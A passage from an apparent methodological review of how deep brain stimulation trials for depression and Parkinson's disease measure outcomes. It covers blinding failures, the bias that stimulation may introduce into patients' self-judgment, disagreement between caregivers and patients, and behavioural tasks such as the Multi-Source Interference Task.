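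This commentary draws largely on Cyron's own patients and on conversations with patient groups, so it doesn't establish how often patient and surgeon are both wrong. Cyron also concedes that DBS sometimes restores a patient's original personality, which may no longer suit the family. His best evidence for a direct effect is that in some patients aggression subsided within hours when doctors moved the stimulation out of the STN.

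When a patient's questionnaire and a clinician's rating improve together in a trial, the rating is not fully independent confirmation, because much of what the clinician knows came from the patient. In the same way, a surgeon's satisfaction adds little evidence beyond the patient's own if it comes from hearing how pleased the patient is.

### Knowing who is stimulated and being stimulated

Trials try to protect ratings by blinding. Every patient has the operation, the device stays off in some of them (sham stimulation), and neither the patients nor the raters know which. This deals with one of two routes by which allocation to stimulation can bias a score:

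allocation → knowledge of the allocation → score

allocation → current in the brain → patient's judgment and demeanour → score

A patient who knows the device is on may feel hopeful and report small improvements. A rater who knows this may look harder for improvement, or choose the lower score when unsure between two. If blinding keeps everyone from telling who is receiving current, patients will still hope, but about equally in both groups, so the effect of hope will cancel out when researchers compare them.

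Blinding cannot remove any effect the current itself has on how the patient judges and behaves, because that effect does not depend on anybody knowing that the current is on. It will occur only in the stimulated group. Randomisation cannot remove it either, since it deals only with confounding. A perfectly blinded, perfectly randomised trial therefore measures the whole effect of the current on the score, including any part that does not come from a change in the illness. In the terms that Hernán and Cole use for differential error, the arrow from treatment to measurement error remains.

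Suppose nobody can feel a device, and stimulated patients sleep as badly as before but mind it less. They tell the interviewer their nights are fine, while the sham patients complain about theirs. The blinded clinician therefore gives the stimulated patients 1 point for sleep and the sham patients 5. The trial finds a benefit that a sleep laboratory would not find, although nobody guessed the allocation and the clinician did nothing wrong.

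In depression, a change in judgment can also be part of recovery, as when a woman stops thinking of herself as worthless. Blinding cannot distinguish this from a change only in how she answers questions. Only a score that does not depend on her judgment, or one taken when the stimulation is not affecting her judgment, could do so.

### How patients and raters find out

Blinding often fails even where it could work. Some patients feel the stimulation, as the agitated patients in Fitzgerald's trial presumably did. Others notice when it stops, particularly after months of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, acknowledge that patients in their depression trial could correctly identify the stimulation settings without being told.

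One way to prevent comparison is to randomise patients before they have experienced stimulation. In *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) randomised patients about two weeks after implanting the electrodes. One programmer at each site knew who was receiving current, and everyone else was masked. Patients in the sham group attended similar programming visits with the device off.

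The drawback is that nobody yet knows which settings suit each patient. Months of open adjustment can find better settings, but the patient also learns what stimulation feels like. Trial designers have to balance better settings against stronger blinding.

Raters can also find out which treatment a patient is receiving, most simply when the patient tells them that the device must have been switched off last Tuesday. Some trials therefore use remote raters, who interview patients by telephone or video, or score recordings, without knowing the treatment or the stage of the trial. If the recordings are shuffled, raters cannot tell which are later and so cannot expect those to show improvement. Remote raters also have no stake in the patient's success, unlike a clinician who has looked after the patient for a year.

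A remote rater still hears answers that stimulation has altered and, on video, still sees the patient's smile. A telephone interview removes part of the influence of demeanour because the rater cannot see the patient, but it makes the rating depend even more on the patient's account. The 8 points for slowness and agitation on the Hamilton scale are hard to score by telephone.

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking participants to guess which treatment they received. *Optimized multichannel 4 mA vs conventional transcranial direct current stimulation* reports a depression trial of weak currents passed through the scalp, in which participants guessed whether they had received no, mild or intense stimulation. The researchers used Bang's blinding index, which, when the choice is between stimulation and none, is the proportion of right guesses minus the proportion of wrong ones.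 Zero means participants guessed at chance level, and 1 means everyone was right.

| Group | Guessed correctly | Bang's index | Believed they were stimulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong current | 19 of 20 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Conventional current | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Sham | 4 of 20 | −0.60 | 80% |

The researchers judged that blinding had failed in the strong-current group, and that group's blinding index supports this. In that group, 95% believed they had been stimulated, but so did most of the sham group, and the difference was just 15 percentage points. Expectation biases the comparison only if it differs between the groups, so the 95% would be far more worrying if the sham group had correctly guessed that they had not been stimulated.

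Researchers can also wrongly conclude that blinding worked. *Efficacy and Neurophysiological Mechanisms of 10 Hz Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, on swallowing problems after stroke, reports that 68% of the sham group guessed their treatment correctly, as did 60% and 76% of two stimulated groups. The researchers concluded that blinding had worked because these percentages did not differ significantly. But similar accuracy can hide a large difference in belief. If those who guessed wrongly believed the opposite, then after a single session 32% of the sham patients thought they had received real stimulation, compared with 60% and 76% of the stimulated groups.

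Who guesses the allocation, and when, also matters. *The Relationship Between Emotion Processing Assessed by an Affect Rating Task* reports that in a depression trial of magnetic stimulation, both patients and assessors wrote down their guesses just before the researchers revealed the allocation. It makes sense to ask the assessors because they give the scores. By the end of a trial, however, a patient who has recovered will guess "stimulated" because of the recovery, so correct guesses may result from the benefit rather than cause it. Guesses collected early avoid this problem but miss anything people work out later. Even when patients guess at chance, the stimulation may still make them answer more cheerfully.

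### Four controlled trials in depression

The best-known controlled trials of DBS for depression differ in the brain area stimulated and in how researchers compared stimulation with sham. In *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation*, Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues (2015) stimulated the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. Holtzheimer and colleagues stimulated white matter beneath the front of the corpus callosum. These two trials both compared stimulation with sham in separate groups of patients.

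The other two used a crossover, in which each patient has a period of real stimulation and a period of sham stimulation, in random order. Bergfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb of the internal capsule*, studied patients from two Dutch hospitals. Wang and colleagues treated patients in Shanghai, with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small structure involved in fear and anxiety. Their blinded result appears in the abstract of a preprint on the same trial, *Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis-Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression*.

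| Trial | Blinded design | Open phase | Blinded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dougherty and colleagues | 30 patients, separate groups for 16 weeks | 20%, 26.7% and 23.3% responded at 12, 18 and 24 months | 3 of 15 responded with stimulation (20%), 2 of 14 with sham (14%) |
| Holtzheimer and colleagues | 90 patients, separate groups for 6 months | 29%, 53% and 49% responded at 12, 18 and 24 months | 12 of 60 responded with stimulation (20%), 5 of 30 with sham (17%) |
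| Bergfeld and colleagues | 16 of 25 patients, 6 weeks of each | 10 of 25 responded (40%) | Average HDRS 13.6 with stimulation, 23.1 with sham |
| Wang and colleagues | 26 patients enrolled, 2 weeks of each | 13 of 26 responded (50%), 9 reached remission (35%) | 9.8 points better with stimulation than with sham |

A response meant at least a halving of the depression score in the trials by Dougherty and Wang. Holtzheimer's team required a fall of 40%, averaged over months four to six, with no worsening in general functioning. The later response rates for that trial come from the text of the review by Dong and colleagues. (A summary table in the same review gives higher ones. It also credits Bergfeld's trial with 15 responders out of 25, which is the number who did not respond.)

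Dougherty's trial was disappointing after the earlier open studies of the same target. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* cites response rates in those studies of 53% at 12 months and 71% at the last follow-up. But with 3 responders on stimulation and 2 on sham, Dougherty's trial could not have settled much. A rough 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from 22 percentage points in favour of sham to 33 in favour of stimulation. The researchers had planned for 208 patients and enrolled 30, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

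Blinding alone does not explain the difference between 71% and 20%. Even after Dougherty's patients entered the open phase and knew they were being stimulated, no more than 27% had responded at any of the three follow-ups. The patients, hospitals or settings must also have differed, or chance inflated the response rates in the first small studies.

Holtzheimer's trial was larger and measured patients' baseline more carefully. Patients had three assessments before surgery, two of them by independent psychiatrists, and the researchers excluded anyone who improved by more than 20% between visits. They averaged the three scores so that one bad day would not distort the baseline. Both groups nevertheless improved during the blinded phase. The team had planned for 201 patients and expected 40% of the stimulated group to respond, compared with at most 18.5% of the sham group. They randomised 90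 before an interim check on the trial's chances of success. For those patients, the interval for the difference in response rates runs from roughly 13 percentage points in favour of sham to 20 in favour of stimulation, which just excludes the expected benefit of at least 21.5 points.

The sham group then had six months of real stimulation. These patients now knew the device was on, yet they did not improve significantly either. Response rates across the whole trial were much higher by 18 months, and Dong and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit comes late. They may be right, but by then there was no sham group, doctors could change medication as well as stimulation settings, and severe depression sometimes lifts after a few years without a new treatment.

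Bergfeld's team thought the earlier trials might have begun the comparison before finding good settings. They spent about a year adjusting the stimulation openly and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, extended this phase if a patient had not reached a stable response. The patients had tried an average of 11 drugs and had two courses of electroconvulsive therapy. Sixteen of the 25 entered the crossover, nine responders and seven non-responders. Their scores were 9.5 points lower with stimulation than with sham. Psychiatric News (2016) quotes the researchers' claim that the benefit "cannot be attributed to placebo effects".

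The difference is large, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap (9.8 to 17.4 with stimulation, 20.6 to 25.6 with sham). But the claim depends on patients not recognising sham after a year of stimulation, and a responder might well notice the loss of stimulation within days and despair. The crossover patients were also a selected group, since 56% were responders, compared with only 40% of those who began. Even without a placebo effect, the illness may not have changed, because a direct effect of the current on how patients judged themselves would have produced the same difference.

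Wang and colleagues used the same strategy, with at least six months of open adjustment, during which Hamilton scores fell by an average of 10.1 points. The preprint's blinded difference was 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 13.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance. It is surprising that this difference is almost as large as the whole open-phase improvement, because hope, extra care and the passage of time usually account for part of an open improvement. The two figures may not cover the same patients. If they do, two weeks of sham stimulation would have reversed nearly all of the open-phase improvement.

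That is easier to explain because the patients could identify the settings. They could also ask to end a phase early and go on to the next, so someone who recognised sham had a reason to report feeling terrible. The stimulation may have worked very well, but the blinded figure no longer rules out an effect of expectation. Wang and colleagues also mention possible carry-over between phases as a complication.

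Fitzgerald's trial also placed electrodes in the bed nucleus, but none of its eight patients responded during the blinded crossover, which tested four fixed settings, or during three more months of blinded stimulation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of patients and the lack of individual adjustment. That explanation is plausible because patients tolerated the fixed settings poorly, but the favourable results at this target still come from a trial in which patients knew what stimulation they were receiving.

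### What a gap between open and blinded results means

Researchers often treat the gap between an open phase and a blinded one as a measure of bias. A little algebra shows which bias it can measure. Let D be the fall in the score due to a real change in the depression, and J the fall due to stimulation's direct effect on the patient's judgment and demeanour. Let K be the fall due to knowing that the device is on, and N the fall that would have happened anyway, through the natural course of the illness, the operation and the extra attention. If these simply add up and blinding is perfect, then

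fall in the open phase = D + J + K + N

blinded difference from sham = D + J

gap = K + N

J, the effect of stimulation on the patient's judgment, is in both the open and blinded results, so it cancels out of the gap between them. Suppose scores fall by 12 points in the open phase and the blinded difference is 6. Those 6 blinded points could all come from improvement in the depression, or 3 could come from improvement and 3 from the effect on judgment. The gap between the open and blinded results is 6 points in both cases. The size of the gap therefore does not show whether the ratings are independent of stimulation or distorted by its effect on the patient's judgment.

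The gap does not isolate the effect of knowledge either, because N can be substantial. *A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate* describes an earlier study of 17 patients who had four weeks of sham before any stimulation. They improved modestly, but probably mostly between the operation and the start of the sham period. Dong and colleagues suggest that in real trials, blinded phases may have been too short to find good settings, and that some electrodes were slightly misplaced. Either would reduce D in the blinded phase and widen the gap without any bias in the ratings.

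The unsuccessful trials are informative about J. If current in the ventral capsule or under the corpus callosum reliably made depressed people describe themselves in much more positive terms, the stimulated groups should have scored clearly better than the sham groups even with no change in their illness, but they did not. Real improvement and more negative reporting may have cancelled out, or the settings may have been too weak to produce either, and Dougherty's trial was too small to exclude much. But these results count against the idea that stimulating a mood circuit is enough to produce a good depression score for months.

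The successful trials do not settle the question. Their differences of 9.5 and 9.8 points estimate D + J, plus some of K if patients recognised the sham phase. The duration helps a little, because a passing high is less likely to explain six weeks of lower scores in Bergfeld's trial than it is to explain an improvement during one programming session. Separate results for each group of items would also help, because a fall confined to guilt and worry would be more suspicious than one that included measured weight.

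The stimulation settings in these trials depended on how patients were doing, which adds a complication. Holtzheimer's programmers followed a written rule. They began at 4 milliamperes, and if the MADRS score had not fallen by at least 10% since the previous assessment, they went up to 6, then to 8, and then added a second contact. This rule stops increasing the stimulation when the score falls, whether the fall comes from D or from J. Bergfeld's and Wang's teams had far more freedom to adjust the settings, and they carried the ones they chose into the blinded phase. If they had chosen some of those settings because patients answered more favourably on them, the crossover would have confirmed only that the settings lowered the score.

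## Reports from caregivers and relatives

Brain stimulation that makes a man with Parkinson's disease cheerful or careless does not act on his wife's judgment, and she can compare his behaviour with how he behaved for years before the operation. She also sees far more of him than a clinician does in an interview. Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, questioned relatives partly because they suspected that patients would be less aware of changes in their own personality.

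Stimulation can still affect a relative's report without changing the illness, by at least two routes:

stimulation → patient's account → relative's report

stimulation → relative's own life → relative's report

Brain stimulation can influence a relative's report in two ways. First, relatives, like clinicians, learn a good deal from what the patient tells them. A wife can see for herself that her husband has stopped pacing, but she knows that he worries less mainly because he says so. Second, the treatment can affect her too. She may be so relieved that he can dress himself that she judges everything else more kindly, or she may be exhausted because he now wants to go out every night. Either could change their relationship, and with it her opinion of him.

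A wife's hopes for the operation can also affect her report, since outside a blinded trial she knows that the stimulator is on. If she hoped her husband would be his old self again, an ordinary day may bitterly disappoint her. She may also blame the stimulator for his bad temper when she would once have blamed poor sleep.

### The caregiver's own burden

*Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (Cavallieri, Ghirotto and colleagues, 2023) combines nine interview studies with 117 caregivers of people who had STN stimulation. Caregivers described feeling unprepared for what followed surgery, and some were frightened by changes in behaviour they struggled to explain. The review cites a follow-up in which more than half of the caregivers judged the outcome unfavourable for themselves after a year. Those caregivers were older, more depressed and more anxious than the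 others.

A depressed caregiver may overstate the patient's problems. *Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson’s Disease Patients* reports a moderate correlation between caregivers' burden and their own depression scores, but burden was also higher when patients had more problems with mood and apathy. The correlation could therefore arise because depressed caregivers exaggerate or because patients' problems make caregivers depressed.

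*Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms* (Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues, 2018) followed 64 Australian patients and their caregivers from before STN surgery through several visits afterwards. Caregivers with a heavier burden rated the patient as more impulsive and less empathic. Burden was most strongly associated, by a wide margin, with caregivers' ratings of the quality of the relationship. Again, causation could run in either direction.

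The same study gives some reason to trust comparisons over time. Most caregivers who reported a heavy burden or an impulsive partner before surgery still did so afterwards, and the group averages did not change significantly. If exhaustion makes a caregiver's ratings equally harsh before and after surgery, its effect cancels out when researchers measure the change.

The effect of burden on caregivers' ratings would not cancel out if burden changed, and for some caregivers it did. A psychiatrist and a neurologist judged that stimulation had caused new psychiatric symptoms in some patients. By six weeks, burden had risen significantly more among these patients' caregivers than among the others. A reliable second opinion would be most useful for the patients with new symptoms. Their caregivers' ratings of impulsiveness had not changed significantly more than other caregivers' ratings, so the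 extra strain did not obviously inflate them. But the questionnaire covers a person's general habits and may not be sensitive enough to detect six weeks of unusual behaviour.

### Relatives who report more change than patients do

In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor*, Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023) reviewed the records of 48 people with Parkinson's disease who had STN surgery in Tel Aviv. Patients and families had rated the patient on a questionnaire about behaviour that depends on the frontal lobes, such as self-control and planning. Their ratings were similar before surgery, but about 16 months afterwards, families reported roughly three times as much deterioration as patients did.

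| Scale | Worsening reported by patients | Worsening reported by families |
|---|---|---|
| Apathy | 1.3 | 4.86 |
| Disinhibition | 1.3 | 4.85 |
| Executive function (planning and organising) | 1.3 | 4.86 |
| Total | 3.7 | 11.7 |

The paper reports these figures inconsistently, so they call for some caution. One passage gives P values between 0.052 and 0.068 for the families' scores, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, while a later passage puts the total and two of the subscales below it. The paper gives 4.85 first as the executive score and then as the disinhibition score. The families' three subscales add up to 14.57, not the total of 11.7. Missing answers might explain that gap, but readers cannot tell which P values are right.

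The same patients also did worse on tests of executive function, including naming words that begin with a given letter. Those scores do not depend on a relative's patience, so they partly support the families' reports. But Levy and colleagues had no comparison group, so more than a year of advancing Parkinson's disease could explain some of the decline.

They also argue that patients noticed less change in how well other people could understand their speech. On a six-point scale, ratings fell by an average of 0.83 points among caregivers, 0.56 among patients and 0.33 among clinicians. The patients' change was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the clinicians', which makes it hard to believe that patients had failed to notice the decline. All the patients and caregivers said the declines in speech and thinking were tolerable given the patients' overall improvement.

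Pham and colleagues assessed 40 patients in Oslo before surgery and after three months of STN stimulation. They added a questionnaire on impulsiveness partway through the study, so only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed it both times. One of its four scales measures lack of premeditation, a tendency to act without thinking about the consequences. The relatives' average score on that scale rose from 20.8 to 24.5 (P = 0.027), while the patients' average rose from 22.2 to 23.5 (P = 0.229). Pham and colleagues concluded that the relatives seemed more sensitive to the change than the patients were.

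The data don't establish that relatives' ratings changed more than patients' ratings. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other can easily arise when the two groups do not differ, and a direct comparison of patients' and relatives' ratings found no significant difference on any scale. The average change was 3.1 points among relatives and 1.3 among patients who answered twice. Treating the two groups as separate samples gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −1.5 to 5.1 points for the difference. After three months, the two averages were only one point apart, and the relatives' scores had risen more partly because they started lower. The researchers also made 17 before-and-after comparisons of personality scores without correcting for the number of tests, and found three significant results when chance alone would produce about one.

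*Subjectively perceived personality and mood changes associated with subthalamic stimulation in patients* (Lewis, Maier and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews in Cologne with patients and caregivers about changes over the year after STN surgery. Six of 27 patients (22%) thought their personality had changed, and 10 of 23 caregivers (43%) thought the patient's had, so at least four caregivers saw a change that the patient did not. Each person decided what counted as a change in personality, so some of those caregivers may have noticed the same behaviour as the patient and described it differently.

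Of 21 patients, 12 said their mood had improved, while others said it had worsened. Those who felt worse had higher scores for apathy and anxiety. The caregivers' interviews covered personality, so they could not be used to check what patients said about mood. Lewis and colleagues also found that standard rating scales did not adequately reflect the changes in mood and personality that patients perceived. An unchanged score on such a scale is therefore weak evidence that a relative has imagined a change in the patient.

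Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found that patients with DBS and their relatives differed significantly on only one of five personality traits, agreeableness. They asked 17 patients, and a close relative of each, to look back over a median of four years and say whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Twelve patients and 13 relatives reported that the patient had become less outgoing, and 11 patients and 14 relatives reported more anxiety and emotional instability. But eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, meaning more helpful and trusting, while relatives tended to report a decrease (seven relatives according to the results section, four according to the abstract).

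Most of the relatives were spouses. A spouse is well placed to notice whether someone has become kinder or more suspicious, but is also likely to have strong feelings about the change. Both raters were also comparing the patient with how they remembered the patient from several years earlier.

### Whether stimulation changes personality at all

Relatives can detect a change in personality only if one has occurred, and some researchers think the evidence that deep brain stimulation (DBS) causes such changes is weak. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argued that writers on the ethics of DBS had greatly exaggerated them. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) reply to this argument in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. According to their summary of it, only 12.5% of first-hand studies provided significant evidence linking DBS to changes in personality, identity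 and related aspects of the self, and the eight primary studies of the question had no control groups. The argument also holds that patients might have changed because their illness had improved, because they had trouble fitting back into social life, or because the illness had previously hidden psychiatric symptoms.

Other evidence makes it harder to attribute personality changes to stimulation. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* notes that Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood, personality and thinking, as can its treatment. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of instruments for measuring personality change, describes one study in which traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened in another 35%. A second study by the same researchers found no change in traits. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact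 on My Life*, only a few of the patients and family caregivers interviewed described a change in personality. Some of those changes passed within months, and others exaggerated traits that had developed during the illness.

Pugh and colleagues accept that such changes appear to be relatively rare and that researchers need better data on how often they happen. They dispute whether controlled trials could show that the current causes them. Suppose researchers switch a patient's stimulator on and off. If his personality changes while his symptoms stay the same, the current is probably responsible. If his symptoms improve and his personality does not change, relief alone is not enough to change it. But if both change together, as Pugh and colleagues say often happens, researchers cannot tell whether the current changed his personality directly or whether feeling better did.

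To separate the effects of DBS on personality from those of the patient's improvement, researchers would need a second group of patients who improved just as much without DBS. Few such patients exist, because doctors usually offer DBS when other treatments have failed. Pugh and colleagues add that knowing the cause would matter less in the clinic than critics suppose, since a distressing change in personality deserves attention either way.

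Scharfenort and colleagues' study comes close to providing the missing group, because it also included 15 patients who received levodopa, a standard Parkinson's drug, through a pump into the intestine. Ten of these patients said their movement had improved. Eleven of their 15 relatives reported more anxiety and emotional instability, as did 14 of the 17 relatives in the DBS group. Much of what the DBS relatives noticed may therefore have come from the disease, from feeling better or from living with a device. The comparison is rough, because the study did not assign treatment at random and the pump patients had typically been on treatment for only six months. The significant disagreement over agreeableness occurred only in the DBS pairs.

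The cause of a personality change matters more when choosing an outcome measure than Pugh and colleagues allow, because the current could directly alter a patient's personality, and so their answers, without changing the illness.

*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that personality change may be an integral part of recovery from OCD, because stimulation targets circuits for thought, emotion and reward. For *Becoming more oneself?*, researchers interviewed 18 OCD patients and discussed how hard it is to define personality change when the illness is psychiatric. In Pugh and colleagues' account of those interviews, some patients felt more like themselves after DBS, while others described new behaviour that felt alien. A relative who says that a patient has become a different person could be describing either experience.

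### When patients and relatives agree

*Triple perspective* (Mellace, Mameli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Milan, found much closer agreement. Six months after STN surgery, 25 patients marked their psychological and physical improvement on two lines from 0 (none) to 10 (major). Twenty-one caregivers and three neurologists used the same lines to rate the patients, with the neurologists rating 20 between them. Neither group saw the patients' answers.

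Patients rated psychological improvement at 6.4 on average, caregivers at 6.1 and neurologists at 5.9. For physical improvement, their average ratings were 7.7, 7.1 and 8.1, respectively. None of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant.

Average ratings can be similar even when raters disagree about individual patients, so the researchers also calculated an intraclass correlation. It compares the differences between patients with the differences between raters of the same patient, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the 20 patients with ratings from all three sources, it was 0.74 for psychological improvement (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.90) and 0.69 for physical improvement (0.27 to 0.88).

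Mellace and colleagues argue that patients can be reliable judges of their own progress. Caregivers, who see the patients every day, and neurologists, who examine them, reached much the same view as the patients, who seemed neither to exaggerate the benefit nor to play it down. The researchers attribute this partly to the patients' good cognition and lack of severe depression. Hospitals screen DBS candidates for cognitive problems and severe depression, so the finding could apply to many of the people who receive DBS. It is also a reason not to treat a patient's report as unreliable simply because the patient has an electrode.

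The figure of 0.74 may overstate the agreement. Its confidence interval runs from poor to good by the researchers' own labels, and they do not say whether 0.74 describes one typical rater or the average of all three. If it is the average, the figure for a single rater would be about 0.49, because averaging removes some of the disagreement. Mood may also have affected the patients' physical ratings, since those with more depressive symptoms after surgery tended to report less physical improvement (a correlation of −0.43, P = 0.0497).

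The wording of the scale may also have hidden disagreement. Its lowest mark was 0, so a wife who thought her husband had become harder to live with had to give the same answer as if he had not changed. The scale also had only one mark for psychological improvement, which covered everything from mood to temper, while Levy and colleagues' questionnaire had separate questions about apathy, self-control and planning. That may be one reason why families in Tel Aviv and caregivers in Milan described what followed the same kind of operation so differently.

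### What agreement and disagreement can show

People who share a source of information will tend to agree whether or not the source is accurate. Suppose that a man tells his wife he has improved by 8 points out of 10, while what she can see for herself suggests an improvement of 2. If she gives his account three-quarters of the weight, her rating will be

0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5

If a patient rates himself 8 and his caregiver rates him 6.5 based mostly on his own opinion, her rating gives his little independent support. A neurologist who has talked to both of them may arrive at a similar score. An intraclass correlation cannot detect an error that all the raters share, so it would stay the same if all three gave every patient 2 points too many.

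In the Milan study, caregivers' and neurologists' psychological ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.71) and less closely with the patients' ratings. The raters could not copy one another's answers, but they had had six months to talk. Caregivers and neurologists may both have seen something that patients missed, the neurologists may have learned it from the caregivers, or both groups may have misjudged how the patients felt. Mellace and colleagues consider the last possibility and conclude that researchers still need to ask patients directly.

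Disagreement between patients and relatives doesn't show who is wrong. When a wife calls her husband impulsive and he denies it, he may have lost insight into his own behavior, or she may have become less patient with him. Scharfenort and colleagues mention patients who feel "happier" while relatives find them "too impulsive", and both descriptions could be true. Ratings from before surgery help a little. The families in Levy and colleagues' study agreed with the patients then, so they were not simply harsher judges by nature. But they might have become harsher after a difficult year, and only evidence from outside the family, such as the patients' worse test results, can make that explanation less likely.

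### Visible behaviour and inner states

Relatives can judge what a person does better than what the person feels. A wife can notice that her husband no longer starts anything unless she asks him to, but she has to infer whether he minds. In *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, a study of 67 patients, caregivers reported more apathy than patients did on questions about planning (7.75 against 5.85) and starting activities (10.84 against 9.01). Their answers to the questions about emotion did not differ significantly.

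Relatives' ratings of apathy can agree with patients' own ratings no better than chance. *Associations between different dimensions of social cognition and apathy in early-to-moderate-stage Parkinson's* compares how 40 patients and their relatives rated the patients' apathy. The average scores were close, at 1.47 from patients and 1.60 from relatives. But within pairs, agreement on the severity of apathy was slightly worse than chance (a kappa of −0.126, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The averages alone would wrongly suggest that either person's rating could replace the other's.

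Some observable behaviour happens in private. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, studied 42 patients taking dopamine agonists, drugs that can cause compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. Patients and caregivers separately filled in the same questionnaire, and their average total scores were almost identical, at 8.71 and 8.43. But the expected differences within pairs ranged from about 19 points lower to 20 points higher, more than twice the average score.

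Three patients in that study scored above the cut-off for hypersexuality on their own ratings, but none did on their caregivers' ratings. Staubo and colleagues suggest cautiously that people with the most serious problems may hide them from caregivers out of shame or for fear of losing their medication. In an earlier Swiss study of 64 pairs, by contrast, caregivers reported more hypersexuality than patients did. Staubo and colleagues also warn that patients and caregivers may both underreport, so even a pair who agree that there is no problem could be wrong.

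Researchers can make a relative's report more informative by asking about particular acts, asking both before and after surgery, and questioning the relative separately from the patient, although these steps don't help with events the relative did not witness.

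## Behavioural tasks as outcome measures

A behavioural task gives a score that does not depend on what the patient, a clinician or a relative thinks of the patient's progress. The patient responds to something on a screen by pressing a key, and the computer records which key it was and how long the patient took. Somebody who feels forgetful may still do well on a memory test, and a patient who has become more easily satisfied with himself does not get a shorter recorded reaction time by judging it more favourably.

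A task therefore avoids the route that runs through the patient's judgment of himself, but another route remains:

stimulation → speed of movement, caution or effort → score

People get better reaction times if they move faster, need less certainty before answering or try harder. Brain stimulation could change any of these without changing the illness.

### The Multi-Source Interference Task

*Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* (Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2019) used the Multi-Source Interference Task (MSIT), which measures cognitive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response in favour of a more suitable one. Cognitive control is poor in both depression and OCD, and it depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Fibres from this region pass through the tissue where the patients' electrodes are implanted.

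The patient rests three fingers of the right hand on keys 1, 2 and 3. Three digits appear, two of them identical, and the patient presses the key for the one that differs. On an easy trial, such as 0 2 0, the answer is 2, which is in the middle, like its key, and the zeros are not distracting because there is no zero key. On an interference trial, such as 3 3 2, the answer is again 2, but it is on the right, where the 3 key is, and the 3s are distracting because 3 is a possible answer.

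Widge's team added photographs to make concentrating harder. Each trial began with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photograph, shown alone for 0.4 seconds. The digits then appeared on top of it, and the patient had up to 1.5 seconds to answer. A cross followed for three to five seconds before the next trial. A session had 144 trials, half of them with interference, and never more than two of the same type in a row, so patients could not predict which trials would have interference. They practised until they were right more than 90% of the time. In the experiment itself, interference slowed their answers by an average of 224 milliseconds.

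### Faster answers with the stimulator on

The 14 patients in this experiment had electrodes in the ventral internal capsule and ventral striatum, the same target as in Dougherty's depression trial. Twelve had depression and two had OCD, and all had received stimulation for at least six months. They did one session on their usual settings. A clinician then switched the stimulator off, and they rested for at least an hour before doing a second session.

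Patients answered 34 milliseconds faster with the stimulator on, which is about 15% of the delay that interference caused. Their error rate was almost the same (1.74% with stimulation, 1.69% without). The speedup was similar on easy and hard trials.

The patients and the researchers knew when the stimulator was on. A patient who has just had her treatment switched off may be worried or disheartened and concentrate less. Stimulation always came first, so patients could also have been slower without it because they were tired.

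Widge and colleagues had some good answers to this. Practice should have made the patients faster in the later session, but they were slower. A few minutes after the MSIT, nine of the patients played a game in which they could earn money by pressing a key many times, choosing between an easy version and a harder one that paid more but was less certain to pay. They pressed equally fast with the stimulator on and off, which is evidence against both tiredness and faster finger movements as explanations. They took a median of 66 milliseconds longer to choose with the stimulator on, so they were not rushing every decision.

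These checks do not fully rule out a loss of concentration, because a short burst of key-pressing for money is unlike paying attention through 144 dull trials. Switching off stimulation after months of use may also cause a temporary rebound, which the researchers expected to exaggerate the contrast. If it did, the 34-millisecond difference partly reflects the harm of withdrawal. The P value was very small, but the 3,785 trials came from only 14 people. The statistical model accounted for differences in their general speed, but not in how much stimulation helped them.

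The researchers also recorded electrical activity through the scalp and could analyse it in eight patients. During the task, stimulation increased the theta rhythm, a wave of roughly four to eight cycles a second that tends to strengthen in the prefrontal cortex when people exert cognitive control. Stimulation did not change the rhythm at rest.

The change in theta correlated with the change in depression scores since before surgery (r = 0.76, P = 0.03), but in an unexpected direction. Patients whose theta increased more with stimulation had improved less. Widge and colleagues suggest that patients whose theta dropped sharply without stimulation may not have undergone lasting changes in their brain networks. That is possible, but with eight patients a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the brain region for this analysis after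 seeing where the effects were largest. The change in reaction time did not clearly correlate with the change in depression.

### Stimulation that participants could not detect

In *Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans* (2021), Basu, Yousefi and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who did not know when they were receiving stimulation. The participants had epilepsy, and doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures.

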